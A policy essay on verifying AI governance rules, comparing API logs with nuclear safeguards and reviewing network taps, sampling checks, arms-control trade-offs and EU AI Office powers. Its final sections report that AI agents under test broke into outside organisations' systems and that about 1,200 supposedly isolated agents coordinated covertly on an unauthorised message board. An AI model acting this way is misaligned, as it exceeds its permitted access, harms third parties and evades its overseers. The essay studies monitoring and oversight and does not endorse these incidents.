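Uranium still exists after someone deletes its entry from a plant's accounts. Either it is at the plant, where an inspector can find it, or it has been moved, leaving the plant with less. A shortfall in the material balance can therefore reveal a diversion.

Nothing similar is true of text. If a provider received a million requests and deleted 1,000 of them from the log, the remaining 999,000 entries would look normal. An inspector would need another record, such as a bill or a customer's own log, to detect the deletion. Numbering the requests in sequence would expose a simple deletion, but a provider that controls the numbering could renumber the remaining entries.

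| | Nuclear material account | API log |
|---|---|---|
| What an entry describes | An amount of material in a place | A past exchange between a customer and a model |
| How an inspector can check it | Weigh or measure the material | Look for another record of the exchange |
| Effect of deleting an entry | The material no longer matches the account | No visible gap unless another record exists |
| Effect of theft | Less material remains | The original text remains |
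| Amount that causes concern | About 8 kg of plutonium, for example | Depends on what the customer asked |

API logs and nuclear fuel accounts share a weakness, because both can accurately record declared activity while omitting activity elsewhere, as Iraq's fuel accounts did. An AI company could keep an excellent API log while running an undeclared model in another data centre.

The lack of a fixed threshold may be a more serious problem for log inspectors than the lack of a balance. The IAEA can plan its visits around the amount of material needed for one bomb. Some AI misuse also depends on volume. Copying a model through its API takes many thousands of exchanges, so an inspector could reasonably look for large totals from linked accounts. But when a user seeks help with a pathogen, one good answer might matter more than a million poor ones, so no token count would separate safe accounts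 from dangerous ones.

### Chips, copies and suppliers

The nuclear comparison fits chips much better than it fits models. Chips are physical objects with serial numbers, so an inspector can detect a theft by counting them. But someone can copy a model's parameters at almost no cost and leave the original untouched, and counting the chips would not reveal that theft.

Even the number of chips shows only how much computation a country could do. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, nevertheless concludes that countries could verify rules on the development and deployment of AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. But visiting the building would not be enough. The Initiative points out that an inspector standing next to a computer can learn essentially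 nothing about its calculations without special tools. An inspector with a radiation detector can learn more about a nuclear fuel assembly.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who favours an international inspectorate, argues that the chip supply chain is much easier to monitor than the nuclear one. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, he notes that there is only one TSMC, the leading manufacturer of advanced chips, and one ASML, which makes the machines needed to produce them, while nine countries have nuclear weapons.

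This slightly overstates the difference because it compares chip suppliers with weapon owners. TSMC's customers sell the chips on to many more owners. Brundage himself expects that inspectors could track the ten largest data centres but would have much more trouble with the largest hundred or thousand. Many advanced chips are also already in use without built-in tracking, as Wasil and colleagues note, so inspectors would have to find them or wait for them to become obsolete.

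Concentration helps less with API logs, because resellers and customers hold many of them, and no provider has logs for open-weight models that people run privately. Counting chips could help show where someone might be running a large model privately, but it would not recover the prompts.

Rules that depend on chips also become outdated as methods improve. For illustration, if developers halved the computation needed for a given ability each year, a limit on training computation would have to fall to an eighth of its original level after three years to prevent the same ability. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, while chemical weapons inspectors still largely use procedures from 1997. Misuse monitors and log formats would change at least as often as the models, so a treaty that listed exact data fields would soon need amending.

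Private ownership does not rule out international inspections, which already cover privately owned nuclear and chemical plants. The government accepts the international obligation and passes laws that bind the owners, and the War on the Rocks plan would work the same way. AI companies may resist more strongly than plant owners because their most valuable assets are in the records and code that inspectors want to see.

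AI companies can also hire the inspectors away. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also loses experienced staff because it limits their service to seven years. An AI inspectorate could pay more, borrow specialists for short periods or rely on AI tools. However, inspectors who hoped to join the companies later might be reluctant to offend them.

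AI has many legitimate uses, as critics often add, but so does nuclear technology, which is why the IAEA inspects power stations. Nuclear inspectors, however, can look for physical signs. Uranium enriched to 60% has few civilian uses, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or one that writes cyberweapons. An inspector can learn more from the text in a log than from the chips, but not always enough to tell whether a use is legitimate, as the grant application for orthopoxvirus research showed.

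### The argument over an "IAEA for AI"

Akash Wasil, who led the study of ten verification methods, is more sceptical about the institution that might use them. In *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, Wasil (2024) points out that governments created the IAEA after atomic bombs had made the danger obvious. In 2024, experts still disagreed about whether and when advanced AI would threaten international security.

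Opinion has shifted somewhat since then. According to AI Frontiers, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. But this support is not an agreement between governments, and people who want a slowdown may still disagree about what to inspect.

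Wasil's other objection is that the IAEA and the OPCW have to leave enforcement to powerful states. Besides the failure over Syria, he cites the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the United States left after a change of president. An AI inspectorate might likewise prove that a country had broken the rules without being able to stop it.

Brundage accepts most of this. He thinks an AI inspectorate would need access to the largest data centres and a reputation for neutrality. In his view, the IAEA largely has the nuclear equivalent of both, and almost nobody doubted its main findings about Iran, yet Iran was bombed anyway. He concludes that such a body may be necessary for some purposes but would not be sufficient. It could check compliance with a minimum set of rules that most governments support, such as measures to keep AI from helping people make biological weapons, so that each country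 would know its rivals were taking at least those precautions.

That seems a reasonable answer, because ordinary inspections can still be useful even if they fail to settle the hardest disputes. Wasil similarly defends temporary agreements, arguing that one on AI would only have to last long enough for researchers to learn how to control more capable systems, which might take 10, 30 or 50 years. Several arms-control agreements worked for more than a decade before they collapsed.

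AI inspectors could have much less warning time than nuclear inspectors, though. The 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a weapon, so that other governments would have time to respond to a violation. Brundage thinks an important change in AI might take months, but could conceivably take hours or even seconds. A monthly check of API logs would be too slow to catch a change that fast. He also doubts that inspectors could easily tell whether a company had switched off an important safety feature. An API log might help if the feature was a misuse monitor, because the monitor's scores would be missing from the entries, but it would not help with a system that the company used only for its own research.

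Some of the disagreement comes from treating two kinds of inspection as one. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) distinguishes the IAEA's checks on civilian nuclear programmes from arms-control inspections, which rival states use to verify that they are keeping an agreement with each other. Panda and McKeon, who have both worked on nuclear weapons policy, find that writers on AI often conflate the two.

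A government that required providers to monitor API logs for misuse could send inspectors to check and fine any provider that failed. Because it would not need the Security Council, much of Wasil's objection would not apply. An agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development, however, would be closer to arms control, and either country could leave.

The IAEA is also an awkward model for such an agreement. Its full inspections apply to states that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The United States and China, as recognised nuclear powers, choose which civilian plants to offer for inspection. An AI inspectorate, by contrast, would have to examine these two countries most closely because they lead in AI.

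Secrecy also divides the two sides. An article in War on the Rocks warns that evidence which reassures a rival can also expose a country's weaknesses. A series of harmless-looking totals could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how quickly a country could redirect its chips in a crisis. A rival could also store the data and analyse it later with better AI. The article therefore calls for "filterability", a design that separates evidence of compliance from other information and lets the inspected party check what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. It acknowledges that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state.

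AI Frontiers replies that the companies' secrets are already easy to steal. Employees change jobs, laboratories share ideas, and foreign governments can bribe staff or break into computers, so inspectors would give away less than critics fear. This argument has some force for training methods, but the risk of theft does not justify exposing customers' data. A hospital whose records passed through an API, for example, never agreed to share them with a foreign government. If whole-lab inspectors could search a company's systems freely, the agreement would need to specify whether customer conversations were included.

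China's willingness to accept inspections is the largest political uncertainty. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, doubts that China would offer the openness that arms control requires, and thinks it may see such proposals as a covert way to hold it back while it is behind. The forum post *Local detours on a narrow path* is more hopeful, because IAEA inspectors already work in China alongside its nuclear authorities. That experience is useful, but those inspectors visit civilian plants that China has offered, not the places where it develops its most important military technology.

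The United States and China have so far agreed only to a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, both announced in September 2026. Neither includes any means of verification or enforcement, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes.

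## Whether rivals could trust the records

If one country inspected another's AI providers, its inspectors would have to assume that a provider and its government might cheat together. The provider could edit its log, leave requests out of it, or run an undeclared model in another building. Engineers have proposed ways to catch each kind of cheating. A government might still refuse to allow these methods, because the equipment used to detect violations may also reveal secrets.

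### Finding what is missing

Omissions are harder to find than false entries, since an inspector has nothing to test if the provider never wrote the entry. Similarly, the Oxford Martin School report on AI verification says that a state can easily prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but that proving it lacks one is much harder. The report also warns that an inspected party could open an entire information system to inspectors while secretly running a second one.

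To check that a log is complete, inspectors therefore need evidence other than the provider's own records. The data centre's network is a good source, because customers' requests arrive over its cables and a model too large for one chip has to pass data between several. Inspectors could record all of this traffic and compare it with the log. But the recording would contain customers' conversations and perhaps the model itself, so no provider would give it to a rival country.

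### Commit first, reveal later

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft that invites criticism, sets out a way around this. Suppose a provider declares that it served only approved models in March. The check would go roughly as follows:

1. Inspectors fit simple monitoring devices, called network taps, to the data centre's cables. Both countries check the wiring. Guards, cameras and other sensors make it hard for anyone to replace a tap or add an unmonitored cable.
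2. Each tap computes hashes of the passing traffic, signs them and sends only the hashes to the inspecting country. Cryptographers call this a commitment, because it ties the provider to that traffic without revealing it.
3. The provider keeps the traffic, or the means to reproduce it exactly, and gives the inspectors a list of which hashes belong to which requests.
4. In April the inspectors choose hashes at random. The provider could not have known in March which ones they would choose.
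5. The provider enters the matching traffic into a sealed facility with no connection to outside networks. Computers there confirm that it matches the hashes and then test it, for instance by giving the declared model the same prompt and comparing the answers.
6. The facility releases a result in a format that both countries agreed in advance, such as pass or fail, and wipes its computers' memory.

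Neither country has to trust the other's chips. Several devices from different suppliers repeat each calculation, and a mismatch shows that at least one is faulty or compromised. The inspected country controls what physically leaves the facility, so a malicious chip inside could read the traffic but would struggle to send it out.

The taps are deliberately simple, to give hackers little to attack. Nobody can reprogram them, and they read only the addressing information on each packet of data. As a result, a single hash may cover the end of one customer's prompt and the start of another's, and the provider's list is needed to separate the two.

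A provider could keep a complete record of what customers sent and received, but probably only a partial record of what its chips did in between. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing prompts and answers would add about 0.01% or less to the cost of running the model. They also note that a tap between servers may receive around 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so they expect such taps to keep random samples or analyse the data as it passes.

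Compulsory storage would conflict with zero data retention (ZDR), as Baker and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest exempting small customers, letting large ones keep their own records, deleting everything after a few days, or storing only a sample. If the sample consisted of every record whose hash began with certain digits, a provider could avoid storing a record it wanted to hide by making trivial changes to it until its hash began with different digits. It would be safer for inspectors to choose the sample from hashes that the provider had already submitted.

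### How many records to check

If a share *p* of the committed records is false and inspectors check *n* of them at random, the chance that they pick at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 0.1% of records false and 3,000 samples, the chance is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%.

| Share of records that are false | Chance that 3,000 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
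| 1% | Almost 100% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 95% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 26% | About 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 3% | About 300,000 |

The size of the log barely affects these figures, so 3,000 samples work as well for a billion requests as for a million. But in a log of a billion requests, the percentage in the bottom row of the table amounts to 10,000 false records, which inspectors would probably miss.

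Repeated checks make detection more likely. If 0.01% of records are false, one monthly sample has a 26% chance of including a false record, but twelve have a 97% chance. The draft relies on this because a country that wants to stay in an agreement must avoid being caught even once. In its model, cheating is not worthwhile if the probability of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught is greater than the expected gain. A 26% chance would be enough if that loss were about four times the expected gain. It is doubtful that the loss would be that large, given how often allies have shielded violators such as Syria from penalties.

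The calculation also assumes that the test detects every false record. If it detected only 80% of them, the 95% chance would fall to 91%, which is tolerable. False alarms are a bigger problem. If the test wrongly failed 0.1% of accurate records, inspectors would expect three false alarms in 3,000 samples, the same as the number of real violations they would expect if 0.1% of records were false. A cheat could then blame every failure on faulty equipment, but if inspectors treated every failure as cheating, the agreement would soon collapse.

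Re-running prompts could cause many such faults, because a model may answer the same prompt differently the second time. Baker and colleagues give several reasons. Models usually generate words partly at random. Some process requests in batches, so one customer's request can affect another's answer. Rounding errors also vary slightly with the order in which computers add numbers. A provider can remove these differences by recording the random choices and the batches and by using whole-number arithmetic. Baker and colleagues think exact repetition is feasible, but the provider would have to start running its models this way before the period inspectors wanted to check.

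### Requests with no record

Inspectors who sample the committed records cannot find a request that was never committed. If a provider handled 10,000 forbidden requests on a server with no tap on its cable, inspectors could check every committed record and find nothing wrong. To detect the omission, they need an independent count of what the data centre did.

The taps provide a count for the cables they cover. If they sent a million hashes in March and the provider's list accounts for 990,000, the provider must explain the other 10,000, and the inspectors know this without reading any traffic. Power meters could provide a second count that includes servers the taps missed. This is the material-balance idea again, but the count would have a large error. According to Baker and colleagues, AI chips can run at anywhere from under 1% to about 90% of their theoretical capacity, depending on the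 work, so an inspector who knows only how long the chips ran knows little about how much they computed.

Neither count includes data centres that inspectors don't know about. To find these, Baker and colleagues propose tracking chips from the factory to their destruction and checking the location of a random sample. They accept that chips already in use would be hard to trace.

### Six layers of checks

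Baker and colleagues combine these tools into six "layers", each of which tries to answer the whole question of whether a country is complying.

| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of the work they do | Existing chips may be too easy to hack |
| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
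| Power meters and other sensors | Sensors help estimate total work, and trusted computers re-run samples of it | Estimates are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Loyal accomplices may stay silent |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Each country spies on the other | Third countries cannot easily check the findings |

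Baker and colleagues consider the layers largely independent. If three layers each had a 30% chance of missing a violation, for example, and their failures were unrelated, all three would miss it less than 3% of the time. The failures would be related to some extent, since one government could put pressure on the chip makers, the data-centre operators and the staff. But Baker and colleagues point out that the government would need accomplices to tamper with the chips or replace the taps, and each extra accomplice might reveal the violation.

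A cheat would choose the method that inspectors were least likely to detect. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching false records but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the cheat would build the data centre, much as Iraq hid its enrichment work from inspectors.

The layers that depend on people could start soonest, because they need little new technology. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with work on its Gemini models, so a large project has many potential witnesses. To protect them, Baker and colleagues suggest that staff regularly visit an office secured by the inspectors, always for the same length of time, so that the company cannot tell who reported something. A government could still restrict a violation to a small, closely watched team. Switching off a misuse monitor for a few favoured customers might take only a handful of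 people. Baker and colleagues also expect automation to reduce the number of staff who could report violations.

Security features in the chips could reveal the most about what the chips did, but they are the hardest to trust. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. If the chips proved insecure, replacing four million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

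### How soon it could work

The Oxford Martin School report does not consider rules on data-centre AI verifiable today, but it forecasts that countries could verify them within a few years. The forecast allows for several difficulties. Developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. Better algorithms may quickly make a given amount of computing power far more capable. Armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, which a treaty may also have to cover. The report expects rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain hard to verify even after five years of serious effort.

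It describes two technical routes, one using confidential computing, which some AI chips already support, and the other using network devices much like the taps. Both send evidence to a neutral data centre that the rivals build and guard together. The report estimates that engineers could design, build and install monitoring devices outside the chips in as little as several months, while new features inside the chips would take several years to become common.

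Several months seems optimistic for a complete system. The report says that the cost, difficulty and timing of the network route are uncertain, and that both the network devices and the plan for the neutral data centre still need research. It also says the confidential-computing route might be introduced quickly, but Baker and colleagues expect that determined attackers could hack the current versions. Their caution deserves more weight here, because the inspected country would have the chips in its own buildings.

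Baker and colleagues list more specific unsolved problems. Nobody had a complete method for working out from tapped data which program a cluster had run, or for detecting code designed to fool a partial re-run. Someone would also have to design sensors and server enclosures that resist tampering. Little or no work was under way on most of these problems in early 2025.

These studies propose designs and do not test a working system. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts but published their paper before formal peer review. The studies also come from a small circle, so their broad agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Miles Brundage helped write both reports, and Baker gave feedback on the draft on network taps.

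### Misuse after a model's release

All three works cover deployment as well as training, which matters because API logs record only deployment. But Baker and colleagues concentrate on large-scale activity, in which thousands of chips run for several months. Someone who asks for help with a pathogen uses a tiny fraction of that computing power. Baker and colleagues think chip features and network taps might be able to verify rules on such small uses, but that power readings would be too imprecise and too few employees would know about them.

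*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* addresses the hardest case, in which a provider secretly lets people use an approved model for a forbidden purpose. Its taps would capture enough to identify every individual run of a model, but finding the forbidden run would be harder. If one exchange in a billion were dangerous, 3,000 random samples would have a 0.0003% chance of including it.

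Random checks are much better suited to rules about how a provider treats all its traffic. Suppose an agreement required a misuse monitor to score every request, and a provider secretly exempted 1% of them. A random sample of about 300 requests would have a 95% chance of including an exempt one. The monitor would search for rare misuse, and the inspectors would check that it had run. They would also have to check that it worked, perhaps by running it on test conversations inside the sealed facility.

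Undercover tests through ordinary customer accounts are less reliable against a dishonest provider. Baker and colleagues warn that it might recognise the testers from their prompts or network addresses and treat them differently. The tests also would not cover models that a company or government used only internally.

### Why arms control is rare

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) explains why rivals may fail to reach a deal even if the monitoring equipment works. As War on the Rocks summarises it, a country needs to see enough to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that the inspecting country could exploit in a later crisis or war. Sometimes no level of inspection satisfies both sides. For example, one country might feel safe only if it knew its rival's computing capacity to within 5%, while the rival considered anything more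 precise than 20% dangerous to reveal. They would reach no deal, even if both preferred a world with fewer chips.

A country can fear inspections without having broken the rules. The Oxford Martin School report gives the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed UN inspectors partly because he worried that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services to attack his regime, though to outsiders his obstruction looked much like hiding weapons.

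According to the report, the severity of the trade-off depends on how sensitive the information is, how much of it is irrelevant to the agreement, and what the other side's spies already know. If a rival has already found a data centre by satellite, declaring its location reveals little.

War on the Rocks also draws on Vaynman and Volpe's comparison of missiles in fixed silos with biotechnology. Silos are easy to see and have no civilian use, but dangerous biological work can share a building with ordinary commercial research. A large AI data centre falls between the two. Its buildings and power supply are visible, but the same chips may serve a hospital and an intelligence agency on the same day. API logs are closer to the biotechnology case, since evidence of a violation would be mixed with the work of thousands of unrelated companies.

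### Better analysis helps both sides

Daley's August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, which proposed that large training runs be declared in advance, argues that AI makes this trade-off unstable. Better analytical tools help an inspector detect a forbidden training run in limited data. They also help the inspector's government combine harmless-looking totals with satellite images, power consumption, job advertisements and scientific publications to learn things it was never meant to know.

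In Daley's account, these problems make each other worse. A country that fears leaks will release less, which leaves its rival less certain. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country can then use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of leaks. AI may also help cheaters evade inspection, and more efficient algorithms may let a country stay below the declared limit while building a more capable system than the limit was meant to allow.

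The argument is plausible, but Daley does not measure either effect, and they could differ in size. Governments already study each other's satellite images and job advertisements without any agreement, so inspections account only for what rivals learn beyond that. An agreement that released one carefully chosen figure might improve detection a good deal while adding little to what a rival could already infer.

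Daley also doubts that every country would want the inspections. If a lead in AI might become permanent, the leading country would lose by warning the one behind, and better equipment would not change that.

### How far private computation helps

The designs described above are meant to reduce the trade-off by giving the inspector an answer without revealing the evidence behind it. The Oxford Martin School report says a perfect version would remove the trade-off, but accepts that no real system will be perfect.

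The claim is fairly strong for the contents of known records. If the sealed facility released a single pass or fail each month, the rival would receive 12 bits a year. Even a separate result for each of 3,000 samples would come to 3,000 bits a month, or roughly 375 characters of plain text. Nobody could copy a model or a bank's files at that rate. Inspectors with access to a whole laboratory's messages and code could take away far more in an afternoon.

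But as with the providers' alerts, even a few bits can give away a valuable secret if a rival chooses the questions. The two countries could agree on every test in advance, but a country that wanted to cheat would then know what to prepare for. The Oxford Martin School report recommends making the testing system open to both sides while keeping some test content secret. The inspected country would then rely on limits on the number and type of answers to protect its secrets, and would have to negotiate those limits with a rival that wanted more answers.

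Private computation helps less with the leaks that worry Daley, which come mostly from totals and timing. Even the stream of hashes could show how busy a data centre was, unless the taps sent hashes at a constant rate. Monitoring equipment can also create new leaks. The report notes that someone who measures a chip's power use a thousand times a second can extract data from the chip even when it uses confidential computing. It suggests analysing power readings in private too, and housing military AI in containers that the owner can move to undisclosed places. Both ideas need more research.

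A sealed facility can be used to examine only what the provider brings to it, so it does almost nothing to detect undeclared sites. Finding a secret data centre still takes spies, satellites, informants or visits to places a government would rather keep closed, so Coe and Vaynman's problem applies in full to those sites.

The privacy protection is also weakest after a failed check. The provider might blame a hardware fault, and a pass-or-fail result cannot show whether that is true. Baker and colleagues list possible next steps: a request for clarification, then a focused investigation, more intrusive monitoring and a temporary shutdown of the chips. The investigation and extra monitoring could reveal more than the routine check did. A country that had accepted routine checks might refuse the closer scrutiny, as North Korea did in 1993.

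## Inspections of AI companies so far

The United States and China have not agreed to let each other's inspectors into their AI companies. Inspection is easier within one jurisdiction, because a regulator can demand a company's records and fine it for refusing. The European Union has such powers over AI models and began using them in August 2026. In most other cases, outsiders have seen only what a company agreed to show them.

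### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act covers AI products offered in the EU, including those from foreign companies. The European Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. Companies with the most advanced of these models must also assess and reduce serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

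The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks and may use its formal powers if those are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three such powers, designed to escalate.

The mildest is a request for information, and the company's answer is the equivalent of a declaration in arms control. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission can ask a company for the documents the Act requires it to draw up, "or any additional information" needed to assess compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

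An evaluation of the model is closer to an inspection. *Article 92* of the EU AI Act permits one if the company's information is insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Commission can then request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including its source code. With API access, the Commission's testers can send the model their own requests, as a customer would, but can't read what other customers have sent.

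*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission request considerably more than API access. The Commission can ask for the model's parameters, access to the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. It can also ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have, if this suits the purpose of the evaluation. The rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

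The Commission can also require the company to turn off any logging of the Commission's own access, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This should make it harder for the company to study the tests and prepare for the next round. But a misuse monitor that works from stored conversations can't detect an attack that wasn't logged. To test such a monitor, the Commission would have to leave logging on and disguise its testers as ordinary customers.

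The Commission chooses the inspectors, who can be its own staff or independent experts appointed from a list or directly from the scientific panel that advises it on the Act. It has to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. The company can object to an expert but has no veto. People who know frontier models well enough to evaluate them have often worked with the companies that make them, so requiring strict independence could leave few candidates. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on this problem.

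If the Commission finds a violation, it can require the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model's sale, or withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's summary. The 3% limit applies to any company with turnover above €500 million. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, 3% of its annual revenue would be about $2 billion.

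In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement. The IAEA has no comparable power over a nuclear plant.

### Whether the EU's powers reach customer logs

Articles 91 and 92 do not mention customers' conversations, and neither do the detailed rules on evaluations. The phrase "any additional information" is broad enough to include some of them if the Commission could show it needed them. If a company claimed that its staff reviewed every serious flag within a day, the Commission could reasonably ask for a sample of flagged conversations and the times at which staff opened them. A request for every customer's prompts over a month would be much harder to justify.

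The right to employee-level access is of limited use for inspecting usage logs, because it concerns access to the model and the companies already restrict which employees can read conversations. Even if the Commission interpreted its powers broadly, it could obtain only records that the provider has.

| Record | Who usually holds it | Could the Commission get it under Article 91? |
|---|---|---|
| Account details, token counts and billing data | Provider | Probably, if it needed them to assess compliance |
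| Conversations under default retention | Provider, for about 30 days | Possibly, on the same condition |
| Conversations stored under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Customer, if it chose to hold them | Not from the provider, which can't open them |
| Conversations under zero data retention (ZDR) | Customer, if anyone | No, because the provider has deleted them |
| Claude traffic that only AWS stores | AWS | Doubtful, because AWS did not develop the model |

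Article 91 applies to the model's provider, so the Commission cannot use it to demand records from a bank or tutoring company that uses the model. As more business customers store their conversations themselves instead of leaving them with the provider, the Commission will be able to demand fewer conversations, even though its legal powers are unchanged.

Logs may also be deleted long before the Commission investigates. The Commission has five years from a violation to impose a fine, and certain steps in its investigation, such as a request for information, restart that period, up to a limit of about ten years. A 30-day log covers less than 2% of the five years. The rules on evaluations contain no general duty to preserve ordinary traffic in the meantime, so the Commission would have to send a request quickly or rely on flagged conversations, which providers keep for longer.

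The Act does mention logs in its rules on "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 21 lets the authorities see the logs these systems generate automatically, as far as the provider controls them. These rules apply from December 2027 at the earliest. The EU's legislators evidently knew how to write a right to inspect logs but did not include one for general-purpose models.

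Under the rules on evaluations, companies might send the Commission information in real time through an API, with the Commission deciding how and for how long. A provider could use this connection to report how many requests its monitors scored and flagged each day. The Commission could then notice a sudden gap without reading any conversations, though it would still rely on the provider's own count.

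If customers' conversations did end up in the Commission's file, it is uncertain who could protect the secrets in them. The rules let the Commission ask the "originators" of documents to mark what is confidential. If a bank wrote a prompt and Anthropic handed it over, the originator could be either company. Anthropic might not know which details would be useful to the bank's competitors.

### The first requests

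The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably more accurate, because his firm represents AI providers in their dealings with the EU.

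One set of requests, about safety, went to about 10 companies with the most advanced models. The other, about copyright and training data, went to about 20 companies, according to the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq puts the second group at more than 30. Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies were among the recipients.

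The safety requests covered the security of the models, their evaluation by outside experts, and how the companies monitor models already on the market. Monitoring is the topic closest to API logs, but Virkkunen's descriptions suggest that the Commission asked how it works and did not request the monitored conversations.

It is not entirely clear how binding the requests were. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, for some AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if it replies with false or misleading information. But under Article 91, which covers general-purpose models, the provider "shall supply the information requested". The companies replied, so nobody has had to settle the question.

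OpenAI and Anthropic received particular attention because their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews article reporting that both had already given the AI Office some documents voluntarily, but that it judged them insufficient. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies more questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had affected Europe. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked what the companies had changed in response, and about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

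In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen explained the second round by saying that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. A company can then file an incomplete declaration in good faith, and a fine for misleading answers does little about an incident the company has not discovered.

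After OpenAI's incident became public, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its past test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had entered outside organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. If each incident involved a single run, an inspector who read 3,000 runs at random would have had about a 6% chance of finding at least one. Anthropic could find them because it had kept the records and had a reason to look again.

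### A dispute over testing

The EU's powers may not cover the incidents that prompted its questions. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not apply to a model that misbehaves during an internal test. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the dispute as the first test of the Commission's powers.

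A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* gave a narrower reading of the exemption. The Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but it will if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as it believes happened with Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The aim is sensible because a break-in does the victim the same harm whether or not the model was on sale. A court might still find that the text of the Act doesn't support this reading.

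If the lawyers are right, an EU inspector could examine how a company monitors its customers but not how it monitors its own unreleased models. API logs would be little help in examining how it monitors those models, because a company's internal tests don't have to go through the system that serves customers.

By early November the Commission had not gone beyond asking questions. Hardwareluxx noted in mid-October that the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty, and Virkkunen told ECO that a formal investigation remained possible.

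The AI Office also has few people for the work. Before the enforcement powers took effect, 40 of its employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. That is about four for each company that received the safety questions. The Commission is building secure facilities where it can test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The AI Office has also opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other companies' models.

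In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several civil-society groups and researchers ask the EU to go further and independently check companies' claims about computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties currently depend on what companies declare about themselves. The IAEA reached a similar conclusion about states' declarations after it failed to find Iraq's secret nuclear programme.

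### Outside reviews of OpenAI's July incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. Two nonprofits, METR, which tests what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control, have examined the incident more closely than any regulator is known to have done. They published reports on it on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own.

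METR examined how the agents behaved, reasoned and cooperated. It found that about 1,200 agents, meant to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. An outsider could not have learned this from Hugging Face's records alone, which would show the attack but not the agents that stayed out of it.

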